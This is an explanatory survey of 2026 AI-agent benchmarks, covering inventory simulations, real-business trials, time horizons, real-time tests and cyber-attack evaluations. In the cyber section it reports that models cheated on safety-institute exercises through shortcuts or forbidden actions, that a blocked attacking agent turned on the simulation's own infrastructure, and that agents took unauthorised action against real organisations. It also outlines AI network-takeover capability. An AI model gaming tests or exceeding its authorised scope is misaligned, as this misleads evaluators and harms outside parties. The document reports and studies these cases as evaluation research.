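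Comparing agents with a simple rule makes their scores easier to interpret. *AutoVend* (2026) has agents manage a network of vending machines in which every restock requires a paid visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a rule-based policy for controlling stock. Higher scores were therefore possible, but the comparison doesn't show whether the agents misjudged demand or judged it correctly and then ordered badly.

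Separating these two failures requires a reference policy that shows what good decisions could have achieved with the information available to the agent. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) points out that many existing reference policies are privileged, meaning that they use information the agent never sees. RetailBench, for example, compares agents running a simulated supermarket with a policy that reads the simulator's internal data. An agent may fall short of such a policy because it made bad decisions or because it lacked that information. A fair reference policy uses only the agent's own observations.

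### Twenty-six weekly orders

In STOCKTAKE, the agent orders a single product for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. The agent starts with 80 units, sells about 20 a week, and tries to keep the total cost as low as possible. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and normally takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week, but is limited to 20 units a week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in storage or in transit costs $1 a week.

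Six hidden processes can disrupt the business, and the agent sees only their symptoms.

| Hidden process | What can go wrong | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A promotion, a seasonal rise or a lasting decline | Noisy sales figures and forecasts |
| Supplier | The cheapest supplier stops shipping or goes out of business | A scorecard that reads one level better than the truth |
| Freight market | Shipping rates rise to as much as four times normal | A noisy price index |
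| Port | Congestion or a customs hold delays every arrival by a week | Ships' waiting times |
| Quality | About 6% of arriving units are defective | A noisy inspection grade |
| Canal | A closure holds up ships and then diverts them around Africa | Ship counts, which crash in the same way for a closure and a false alarm |

Each week, the agent can lock in the current freight rate for a period, fly in stock, pay $40 to have an arriving batch inspected, or pay $25 to $30 to learn the true state of the supplier or the canal. It then places one order, which can be for zero units, with a written rationale. The simulation doesn't advance without the rationale, so each run produces 26 statements of what the agent thought was happening.

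A random seed, the number that starts the simulator's random draws, fixes every disruption and noisy reading before the agent begins. The agent's choices affect how much a disruption costs but not whether it happens, so different policies can be tested on the same events. Deb and Krishnan chose 50 seeds. Twelve have short, separate disruptions (isolated), 15 have several weeks of port congestion during a rise in demand (persistent), and 23 have three or more disruptions at once (compound).

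### The floor, the reference policy and the skill score

The lower point of comparison, or floor, is a textbook rule that ignores every warning sign. Each week it orders enough to bring the stock on hand and in transit up to a fixed target,

$$S = \mu L + z\sigma\sqrt{L}$$

where $\mu$ is average weekly demand, $L$ is the number of weeks an order has to cover, $\sigma$ measures how much demand varies, and $z$ sets the safety margin from the costs of storage and missed sales. With Deb and Krishnan's values, the target is 20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × 2, or about 93 units. If 66 units are already on hand or on the way, the rule orders 27.

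The upper reference policy receives the same weekly readings as the agent and processes them with Bayes filters, one for each hidden process. A Bayes filter keeps a probability for every state the process could be in. Each week it adjusts these probabilities for how often such states begin and end, then raises those that fit the new reading and lowers the rest. For example, suppose the filter assigns a probability of 100% to the canal being in its warning stage. The chance that a real closure follows is 50%, and the chance of a false alarm is 20%. If the ship count crashes, which happens in either case, the filter puts the probability of a real closure at 0.5/0.7, or 71%, and the next week's count usually shows whether the closure is real.

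To choose an action, the policy draws about 200 possible futures from these probabilities. It estimates what several orders and protective measures would cost in each future and picks the option with the lowest overall cost. Because the draws are random, the researchers ran it 20 times on each seed and used the average cost. An agent's skill score is its saving relative to the floor, as a share of the reference policy's saving:

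$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{floor}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{floor}} - C_{\text{reference}}}$$

Suppose the floor costs $10,000 and the reference policy costs $8,000. An agent that spends $8,500 has saved $1,500 of a possible $2,000, so its skill is 0.75. One that spends $10,600 scores −0.30, because ignoring every symptom would have been cheaper. An agent can also score above 1, because the reference policy is based on what is likely to happen, which is sometimes not what does happen.

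The ratio becomes unstable when the two policies cost nearly the same. If their costs differed by only $400, the same $600 overspend would score −1.5 instead of −0.30. Deb and Krishnan discarded candidate seeds where the costs were very close, but the difference is still below $700 on three of the 50 seeds. On one other seed, the floor was cheaper than the reference policy, so they left that seed out of the skill averages.

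### Similar diagnoses, very different costs

In July 2026, the researchers ran each of four models once per seed. They used a small language model to record which of the six processes the agent named as a current problem in its rationales. They counted a disruption as detected if the agent named the affected process during or after the disruption, and counted a stockout in any week when available stock fell short of demand.

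| Model | Disruptions detected | Mean skill | Median skill | Seeds on which it cost less than the floor | Correctly diagnosed weeks with a stockout, persistent seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 | 43% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 | 40% |

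All four models usually named a disruption in the week it began. Grok and DeepSeek were slightly quicker than the other two, but on average they did worse than the rule that ignores symptoms. So differences in how many disruptions the models noticed can't explain much of the difference in cost.

DeepSeek usually did better than its average suggests. Its median skill was above zero and it beat the simple rule on more than half of the seeds, but some very expensive runs pulled its average down. A company choosing an agent might still avoid DeepSeek because of those runs. Grok lost to the simple rule on most seeds.

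### Responding too little and paying too much

Claude Sonnet 5 responded too little on one of the persistent seeds, where the port was congested from week 17 to week 24 and demand rose from week 20. In week 16, it noted that ships were waiting longer and skipped its sea order to wait for conditions to ease. By week 22, it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing, citing "a very large pipeline" of 104 units on the way. Those units were stuck behind the congestion it had described.

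The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared. Sonnet handled the congestion badly and went four weeks in a row without stock, at $660 to $823 a week, which made up about a third of its total cost of $8,539. It still beat the floor, a rule that ignored the congestion and cost $9,101 on this seed. The reference policy cost $6,932, so Sonnet's skill was 0.26.

DeepSeek did the opposite on a seed where the canal closed for two weeks. It correctly recognised the closure, but then locked in the freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already in transit. Those units together equalled almost ten weeks of normal demand, and storing them would cost nearly $200 a week. The canal soon reopened, but the agent had already committed the money. Its skill on this seed was −1.45, meaning that it spent more than the floor, and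 the excess was almost one and a half times what the reference policy saved.

Overspending also explains why stockouts alone are a poor measure of skill. Grok and DeepSeek had two of the three lowest stockout rates in correctly diagnosed weeks across all seeds, at 24% and 26%, but the highest costs. Sonnet had the highest stockout rate, at 34%, and the second-best skill score. Deb and Krishnan measured the overspending directly only for Sonnet, and inferred it from transcripts for Grok and DeepSeek. On each of the nine seeds where Sonnet did worse than the floor, its air freight bill was larger than the whole difference. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so Sonnet was mostly overpaying to deal with real problems.

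GPT-5.4 had the best skill score of the four, although it rarely used the protective measures. In 87% of the seeds with a spike in freight rates, it never fixed the rate, and in 63% of those with serious quality problems, it never ordered an inspection, even though it named these problems in its rationales. Not acting may often have been the right choice, though the researchers treat it as a failure. A batch of 20 units with 6% defects contains 1.2 defective units on average, and an inspection recovers about 70% of them. Even if each recovered unit saves $15 in repairs and $20 in missed demand, the inspection saves about $29 and costs $40. Fixing the freight rate helps only if the agent does it before the rate peaks, so it may be too late once the agent recognises a spike.

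### Did the agents know enough to act?

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly in acting, not in understanding the situation. Their evidence is better suited to this question than the earlier comparisons of answers and actions, because it measures how much each mistake costs the business. But they acknowledge that the reference policy has an advantage, since it knows the true probabilities behind every process, while the agent receives only a description in words.

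This matters for Sonnet's decision to wait. Once the port is congested, the chance that it stays congested for another week is 85%, up to a limit of eight weeks. The reference policy can therefore calculate that the congestion has about an even chance of lasting at least four more weeks (0.85⁴ = 0.52). Sonnet wasn't told this, and skipping one order would have been more reasonable if such delays usually ended within a week or two. By week 22, it had seen enough to know that it shouldn't wait, but it may have made its first mistake because it didn't know how long congestion lasts. Giving the agents the same probability tables would show how much of the shortfall remains.

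The detection rate can also overstate an agent's understanding. An agent gets credit just for naming the right process, but to choose a good order it also has to judge how severe a disruption is and how long it will last. The rate doesn't count false alarms either, so an agent that saw trouble everywhere would score 100% and would probably overspend. Equal detection rates therefore don't prove that the four models understood the situation equally well. The rates could also be too low, because a model may notice things it doesn't write down. A second language model agreed with the first on 89% of the sampled weeks about which real disruptions the agent had named.

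The stockout figures are even harder to interpret as failures to act on knowledge. Every model ran out of stock more often in the disrupted weeks it diagnosed correctly than in those it missed (26% versus 14% for GPT-5.4), probably because severe disruptions are both easier to notice and more likely to cause stockouts. A stockout may also result from an order placed three weeks earlier, before there was anything to diagnose. Some stockouts may have been unavoidable or too expensive to prevent, so it would help to know how often the reference policy ran out of stock in the same weeks.

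The simulated world is also simpler than a real business. It has one product, the disruptions occur independently, and the agent can't cause or prevent them. These simplifications make it possible to calculate the reference policy, but they leave out the bargaining and competition in Vending-Bench. The researchers chose difficult seeds, so the scores don't reflect an ordinary half-year. Each model ran only once per seed with one set of instructions, and developers have since released stronger models. The comparison between models is more reliable than any single score because all four had the same information and the differences in cost were large. An agent's weekly descriptions of the importer's problems would have been a poor guide to the costs its decisions led to.

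### When the agent spends real money

Running the agents in these simulations costs real money. Andon Labs puts the fees for one simulated year at $104 for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra ended the year with $1,087 more in simulated money than Sol but cost $706 more to run. If the vending profits had been real, the extra fees would have used up most of that advantage.

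In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which gives results from a test in which AI agents ran real businesses. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three models each started five businesses they had devised themselves, with $1,000 for each business. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting and a way to take payments, and they worked without human help. They had to deliver within 24 hours and couldn't send unsolicited sales messages. Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit.

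| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and the model that sold nothing came first because it spent the least. It spent $65 per business on advertising, according to Faisal. A policy of spending nothing would have beaten all three models, much as STOCKTAKE's floor beat Grok on most seeds. But few new businesses make a profit in 77 hours, and advertising that looks wasted after three days may bring in customers later. Fable's 11 sales might have been the start of a viable business, or it might have been spending more to win customers than they were worth. Determining which would require a longer test and data on how much each customer cost to win and how much each one spent.

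## Tests against the clock

In STOCKTAKE, an agent can think about its weekly order for as long as it likes because the simulated week doesn't end until the order is placed, whereas a real deadline can pass while the agent is still thinking.

People often confuse two time-based measures of AI agents, though an agent can do very well on one and badly on the other. A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. A real-time test measures whether the agent can act before the situation changes.

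### Measuring difficulty in human hours

The best-known time horizons come from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task, scores the runs with automatic outcome checks, and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for the curve as

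$$\log\left(\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For example, if an agent has $\alpha = 4.79$ and $\beta = 0.69$, its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

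| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent's 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If the curve held for very short tasks, its 99% horizon would be 73 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

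GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks near that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which METR needed because its previous set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had put the doubling time at seven months, or about threefold growth a year, possibly falling to four months in 2024.

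### How far to trust a horizon

The human times are less precise than a smooth curve suggests. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR typically had about four people attempt each task, and that for 29% of its 228 tasks it had to use an expert's estimate because too few people succeeded or the times were unusable.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for these problems. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

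The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of growth is much more certain than any single horizon. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it is.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that collecting better human data by having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million.

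Another objection is that human time may be a poor measure of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best current models are far beyond this flat stretch, so the finding mostly changes how to interpret earlier progress. But difficulty could also level off among the new, longer tasks, and only the same kind of analysis would reveal it.

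METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and the people who did them had no prior knowledge of the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task with what a new hire or freelancer, rather than an experienced employee, could do in two hours. In other fields, it found that time horizons showed similar exponential growth but had very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

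Work that a program can't score is even harder for agents. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two examples from METR's November update. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

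*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam estimated those horizons from the models' scores on a different index, so some of the difference may come from the conversion. The comparison is a good reason not to use a horizon to predict what an agent will do in an office, but the exact ratios deserve less weight.

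### A long horizon says nothing about reaction time

None of these horizons measures how long the agent took. METR explains that the two hours in a two-hour horizon describe the task, not how long the agent can work alone. It doesn't publish agents' running times because they depend heavily on the company running the model and on the setup. It says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

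Even that speed doesn't show whether an agent can meet a deadline. An agent might finish a two-hour programming job in twenty minutes, partly because it writes long stretches of code in one go, and still need thirty seconds to respond to anything. That delay is fine in the airline case if the cancellation window closes in an hour, but it would make the agent useless for steering a car, however long its horizon.

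### Environments that keep moving

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls an environment synchronous if it stands still while an agent reasons, as a code repository usually does. A real-time environment keeps changing, and the agent's action takes effect in whatever situation exists when the agent produces it. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, write the agent's total reward in such an environment as

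$$r = \sum_t R(a_{t+\Delta_t} \mid E_{t+\Delta_t})$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the time the agent spends on a decision it begins at time $t$, $a$ is the action, and $E$ is the state of the environment. The agent chooses $a$ from what it sees in $E_t$, but the reward $R$ depends on $E_{t+\Delta_t}$, which the agent hasn't seen.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three simple video games. The agent crossed a road through moving traffic, steered a growing snake toward food that soon disappeared, or cooked with a partner who didn't wait for it. The game advanced one step each time the agent generated a set number of tokens. If the agent hadn't chosen a move by then, the game made a default one, such as keeping the snake going straight.

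The researchers compared two ways of using DeepSeek's models. A reactive agent used V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chose a new move at every step. A planning agent used R1, which reasons at length, and planned several moves ahead. On a scale from 0 to 1, the planning agent averaged 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step but only 0.05 with 4,000. In one game, it was still reasoning about the snake's position at step 1 when the game had reached step 3, and it then steered the snake into a wall by following the outdated plan.

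The reactive agent scored about the same at every speed, but it couldn't look far ahead. When the researchers made the games harder and kept the limit at 8,000 tokens, its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15. It went for the nearest food and trapped itself.

Running both models at once worked better. In this design, called AgileThinker, R1 plans continuously while V3 picks each move using the latest position and what R1 has written so far. AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the deadline tightened, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games got harder. It also used more computing power than either agent alone.

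These deadlines were generous in human terms, since a person playing any of these games would expect to move several times a second. Wen and colleagues measured DeepSeek's speed at about 0.047 seconds per token, so 4,000 tokens took about three minutes. They repeated the experiment with a real clock and allowed six minutes per step. The planning agent still scored only 0.12 in the road game, 0.04 in the snake game and zero in the kitchen, compared with 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89 for AgileThinker. Faster models and servers would do better than DeepSeek did in 2025, but the gap to human speed is very large.

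Meta's *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on everyday office and household tasks while a clock runs. It has 800 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, plus 320 variations that add technical faults or other agents. Time passes while the model thinks and writes, and emails and replies can arrive before it finishes. In one scenario, the agent has to message the colleagues its user will meet that day to ask who is ordering the cab, then order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

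A checking program compares every change the agent makes with the changes a correct solution requires, and checks that each happened within an allowed time window. It agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs. GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42%, but it failed on the time-sensitive tasks. These tasks require more than speed. In the cab scenario, an agent can fail by reasoning for too long, ordering the cab before the three minutes are up, or never checking for replies. The pass rate combines these failures, so telling them apart requires the timestamps in the transcript.

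### When the worse decision wins

More reasoning usually improves a decision and always delays it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly the situation changes. Suppose a decision is right with probability $q$ and takes $d$ seconds, and the situation changes at random about once every $\tau$ seconds. If a decision made for the old situation is worthless, the chance that the agent's decision is both right and still relevant is

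$$q\,e^{-d/\tau}$$

One model might answer in one second and be right 70% of the time, while another takes eight seconds and is right 95% of the time.

| Situation | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 70% | 95% |
| Changes about once a minute | 69% | 83% |
| Changes about every ten seconds | 63% | 43% |

The slow model easily beats the faster one in a paused test but does much worse than it when the situation changes every ten seconds. They perform equally well when it changes about every 23 seconds. The choice between them therefore depends on how fast the real environment changes, so a paused test alone isn't enough to make it.

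*StreamDecisionBench* (2026) found such a reversal with much newer models, which had to keep a decision up to date as new text arrived. With no time limit, a fast model called Jev was 27.5 to 37.5 percentage points less accurate than Luna, Terra and Astra at a low reasoning setting. In the live test, Jev beat all three by 6.4 to 13.0 points.

The researchers also compared each model with an oracle that always judged correctly, to find out whether the model was losing points to delay or to poor judgement. Perfect judgement would have added little to the scores of the three slower models, because they were losing points mostly to delay. Jev would have gained much more from better judgement.

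Turning off reasoning helped one of the slower models, Terra, but badly hurt another, Luna. Terra's typical response became 0.77 seconds faster, and the model closed about half of its gap with Jev while still answering correctly 81.9% of the time without a time limit. Luna sped up more, by 1.13 seconds, but its accuracy without a time limit dropped by 46.4 points, and its live score fell to 30.9%.

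Kang and colleagues measured the same trade-off in milliseconds, using models from the Qwen2.5 family with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They stored the models' internal numbers with fewer bits, which makes calculations faster but less precise. The models played the fighting game *Street Fighter* and traded Nvidia and Amazon shares in a simulation based on one day's prices. In the trading test, every agent saw the same information, and those that answered sooner got better prices.

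| Test | Model size | Average bits per number | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | 17.20% daily return |
| Trading | 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 ms | 26.52% |
| Trading | 7 billion | 16 | 619 ms | −3.28% |
| Trading | 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −12.94% |
| Street Fighter | 7 billion | 7.2 | 354 ms | 2.33 rating |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 6.8 | 195 ms | 5.99 |
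| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion | 8 | 142 ms | −1.25 |

The largest model was best at trading, and the 3-billion-parameter model was best at *Street Fighter*. Answering faster made the 7-billion-parameter model trade worse. Kang and colleagues attribute this to its poor decisions, which faster answers don't fix. *Street Fighter* accepts only about five actions a second, so answering in less than 200 milliseconds gives no advantage.

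The trading returns depend on a rule that the researchers chose for how much a faster answer improves the price. They also tried several levels of compression and reported the best for each model on the same data, which favors the compressed versions. Matches between two copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, one using 8 bits and the other 16, give a cleaner result. Storing a model in 8 bits normally reduces its quality very little, and the 8-bit copy answered in 222 milliseconds instead of 349 and won 72.5% of the matches. Slightly more compression raised its win rate to 80%, but that is only three more wins in 40 matches and could easily be luck. With heavier compression, the model answered in 178 milliseconds and won 12.5%.

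### Separating the model from the server

A deadline in seconds tests the computer as well as the model. The same model can miss a deadline on a busy server and meet it an hour later, and a company can raise its score by renting faster chips.

Counting tokens instead of seconds avoids differences in hardware, because a model generates the same number of tokens on any machine. Wen and colleagues found that the token count predicted DeepSeek's running time almost perfectly. But token counts are not a fair measure of time across different models, because a small model may write several tokens in the time a large one takes to write one, and models divide text into tokens differently. Wen and colleagues warn against such comparisons and designed their test to compare ways of using the same models.

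Kang and colleagues tested one family of models on a single type of graphics card, the RTX 5090. This makes the delays reproducible but ties the results to that card. On faster hardware, a larger model might win at *Street Fighter*. The 14-billion-parameter model, which performed best at trading, ran across several cards, so it had more computing power than the smaller models.

Gaia2 (Froger et al.) has to time models that run on other companies' servers, so it pauses the simulation while a model responds, then moves the clock forward by the time the response took to generate. Delays from outages or request limits therefore don't count as response time, but a model running on faster servers would still have an advantage.

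The harness also adds delay. Froger and colleagues gave every model the same harness, which allows one tool call at a time, and then tried a version that allows several at once. This saved time and tokens but didn't improve scores, so the simpler harness probably wasn't limiting them. They tested only that one alternative, and a harness like AgileThinker, which lets an agent act while it is still planning, is a much bigger change.

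Testers can also add the delay themselves by running one model on the same live task and holding back each action for one second, then five, then twenty. Plotting the scores against the delay would show how much each added second lowers performance on that task, and a company could find its own server's delay on the curve.

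## Tests with an attacker or a defender

An attacker or a defender changes the situation in response to the agent, unlike traffic, which moves the same way whatever the agent does. Poker opponents respond too, but within rules that both sides know. In computer security, nobody can list all the possible moves, and no program can therefore calculate the best one, so testers have to run the agent against a working system or a live opponent.

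Agents play one of two roles in these tests. In an authorised security test, the agent attacks a system that the testers control, which shows what a criminal might do with the same model. In a test of the agent's own security, the agent does ordinary work while people or programs try to misuse it. Both are forms of red-teaming, or testing a system by deliberately attacking it.

### From exam questions to whole networks

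A model can know a lot about security and still be a poor attacker. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) found that models answered about 70% of security exam questions correctly but had success rates of 20% to 40% in contests where each agent had to break into its opponents' machines while repairing its own and keeping its services running. These figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing earns marks on a multiple-choice exam and a contest score depends on the opponent. The models are also more than a year old. But an exam can't show whether a model could use what it knows on a running system, so testers have built harder tests.

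| Test | What success proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | The model can recognise correct statements about security | Whether it can use them on a running system |
| Single exercise with a hidden string | The agent reached something that it could not have guessed | Whether it used the intended skill, and whether it can link many steps |
| Simulated network without defenders | The agent can plan and carry out a long attack across many machines | Whether it would succeed if someone were trying to stop it |
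| Simulated network with an active defender | The agent can succeed against an opponent that reacts | Whether a better defender would have stopped it |

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a string of characters (the flag) in a system with a security weakness. The agent passes only if it retrieves the string, and gets no credit for a convincing explanation of the weakness. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades such exercises from beginner to expert level. No model could complete the expert ones before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, that Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of attempts at them. By May 2026, the model was solving even the longest exercises every time, including ones that would take a human expert more than eight hours. Exercises this easy can no longer show which of the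 best models is strongest.

A retrieved flag doesn't show how the agent got it. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, used shortcuts or forbidden actions instead of the intended solution. A shortcut may take ingenuity, but it isn't the skill the exercise was supposed to measure. Somebody has to read the transcript to find out whether the agent solved the exercise as intended.

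AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network, to test whether an agent can link many such skills. A complete takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. An agent that had a 95% chance of getting each step right and could not retry would finish 19% of the time.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model finished in 6 of 10. An average number of steps can hide a complete success. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which got about halfway on average, to step 17, but took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts.

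An attacker may need only one success, so pass@k matters more here than consistency. An agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts. This calculation assumes that failures have no consequences, which is true in The Last Ones because nobody is watching and alarms have no effect. On a monitored network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the other nine much harder.

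The Last Ones also contains a route that its designers planted, so solving it doesn't show that an agent could break into a network without one. AISI's newest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

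This is a large advance on the April results, and it answers the objection that agents only follow trails laid for them. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests, so the result doesn't show what members of the public could do with the model. A set-up error also gave the agent a head start, and Zero Energy still had no security team to respond to the attack.

### What a defender changes

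In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran the same simulated networks with and without a second agent defending them. Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that can run on a company's own computers. On the networks of 6 and 30 machines, the researchers counted the flags the attacker captured within an hour. On the other two networks, where sessions had no time limit, they counted the machines it took over completely.

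| Network | Defence | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| 6 machines | One machine defended | 4 of 6 flags |
| 6 machines | All machines defended | No flags |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines | One machine defended | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines | All machines defended | No flags |
| Company network | None | 11 machines in about 4 hours |
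| Company network | Opus 4.6 | 6 machines in about 12 hours |
| Company network | alias2-mini | 11 machines in just under 5 hours |
| Military exercise | None | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over several sessions |
| Military exercise | Either model | No machines in 5 to 7 hours |

According to the abstract, defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. Some defenders, however, made little or no difference. Defending one machine out of 30 barely changed the result, and on the company network the attacker did as well against alias2-mini as it did with no defender. In the six-machine network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, so the attacker went in through the other one. A fixed exercise can't show whether an agent will change its plan when a defender blocks it.

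The zeros are also less impressive than they look, because the defenders in the 30-machine network stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable. The score counted only stolen flags, so a defence that shut down the whole business would have earned full marks. The contests in CAIBench are better in this respect because they require agents to keep their services available.

In the military exercise, the attacker without an opponent had far more time. In one early session of about four hours, it took only three machines, so a short defended session in which the attacker took none should be compared with those three, not with 16. When alias2-mini was the defender, it also contributed little to the result, because it put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones under attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the network's existing security for that result.

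Most of the researchers work for a company that develops security agents, and they report only one session for each defended set-up. The study is still good evidence that a capable defender can slow or stop an attack that succeeds on an undefended network. It doesn't show how often a defender would do so, or how GPT-6.2 Astra would perform against a skilled human team.

An agent that solves the network in an authorised test may still have exceeded the test's limits. When defenders blocked the attacker in this study, it sometimes attacked the equipment running the simulation, and the researchers had to add explicit limits to its instructions. AISI has disclosed a more serious case, in which agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Checking that an agent stays within its permissions requires a record of everything it contacted,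 including systems that don't affect its score.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. It described a leap in the model's ability to find flaws and to exploit them, both of which an attacker needs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for each and found it much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

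Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Several of the sceptics who had argued that the two models were equally good were relying on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

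Exploitation is comparatively easy to check because a successful exploit changes what a program does. In the benchmark CyberGym, the agent has to make a program crash. The crash counts only if it doesn't also happen in a repaired version of the program, which confirms that the agent used the right flaw. Another benchmark, ExploitBench, gives partial credit for each stage on the way to complete control. This is informative about weaker models but can make them look more dangerous than they are. According to CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% without gaining complete control in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models gained it in an average of 20.

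Finding flaws is harder to measure, and Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark on which the best models could still improve. It looked instead at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may reflect a better model, but it may also reflect more searching, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage for the search.

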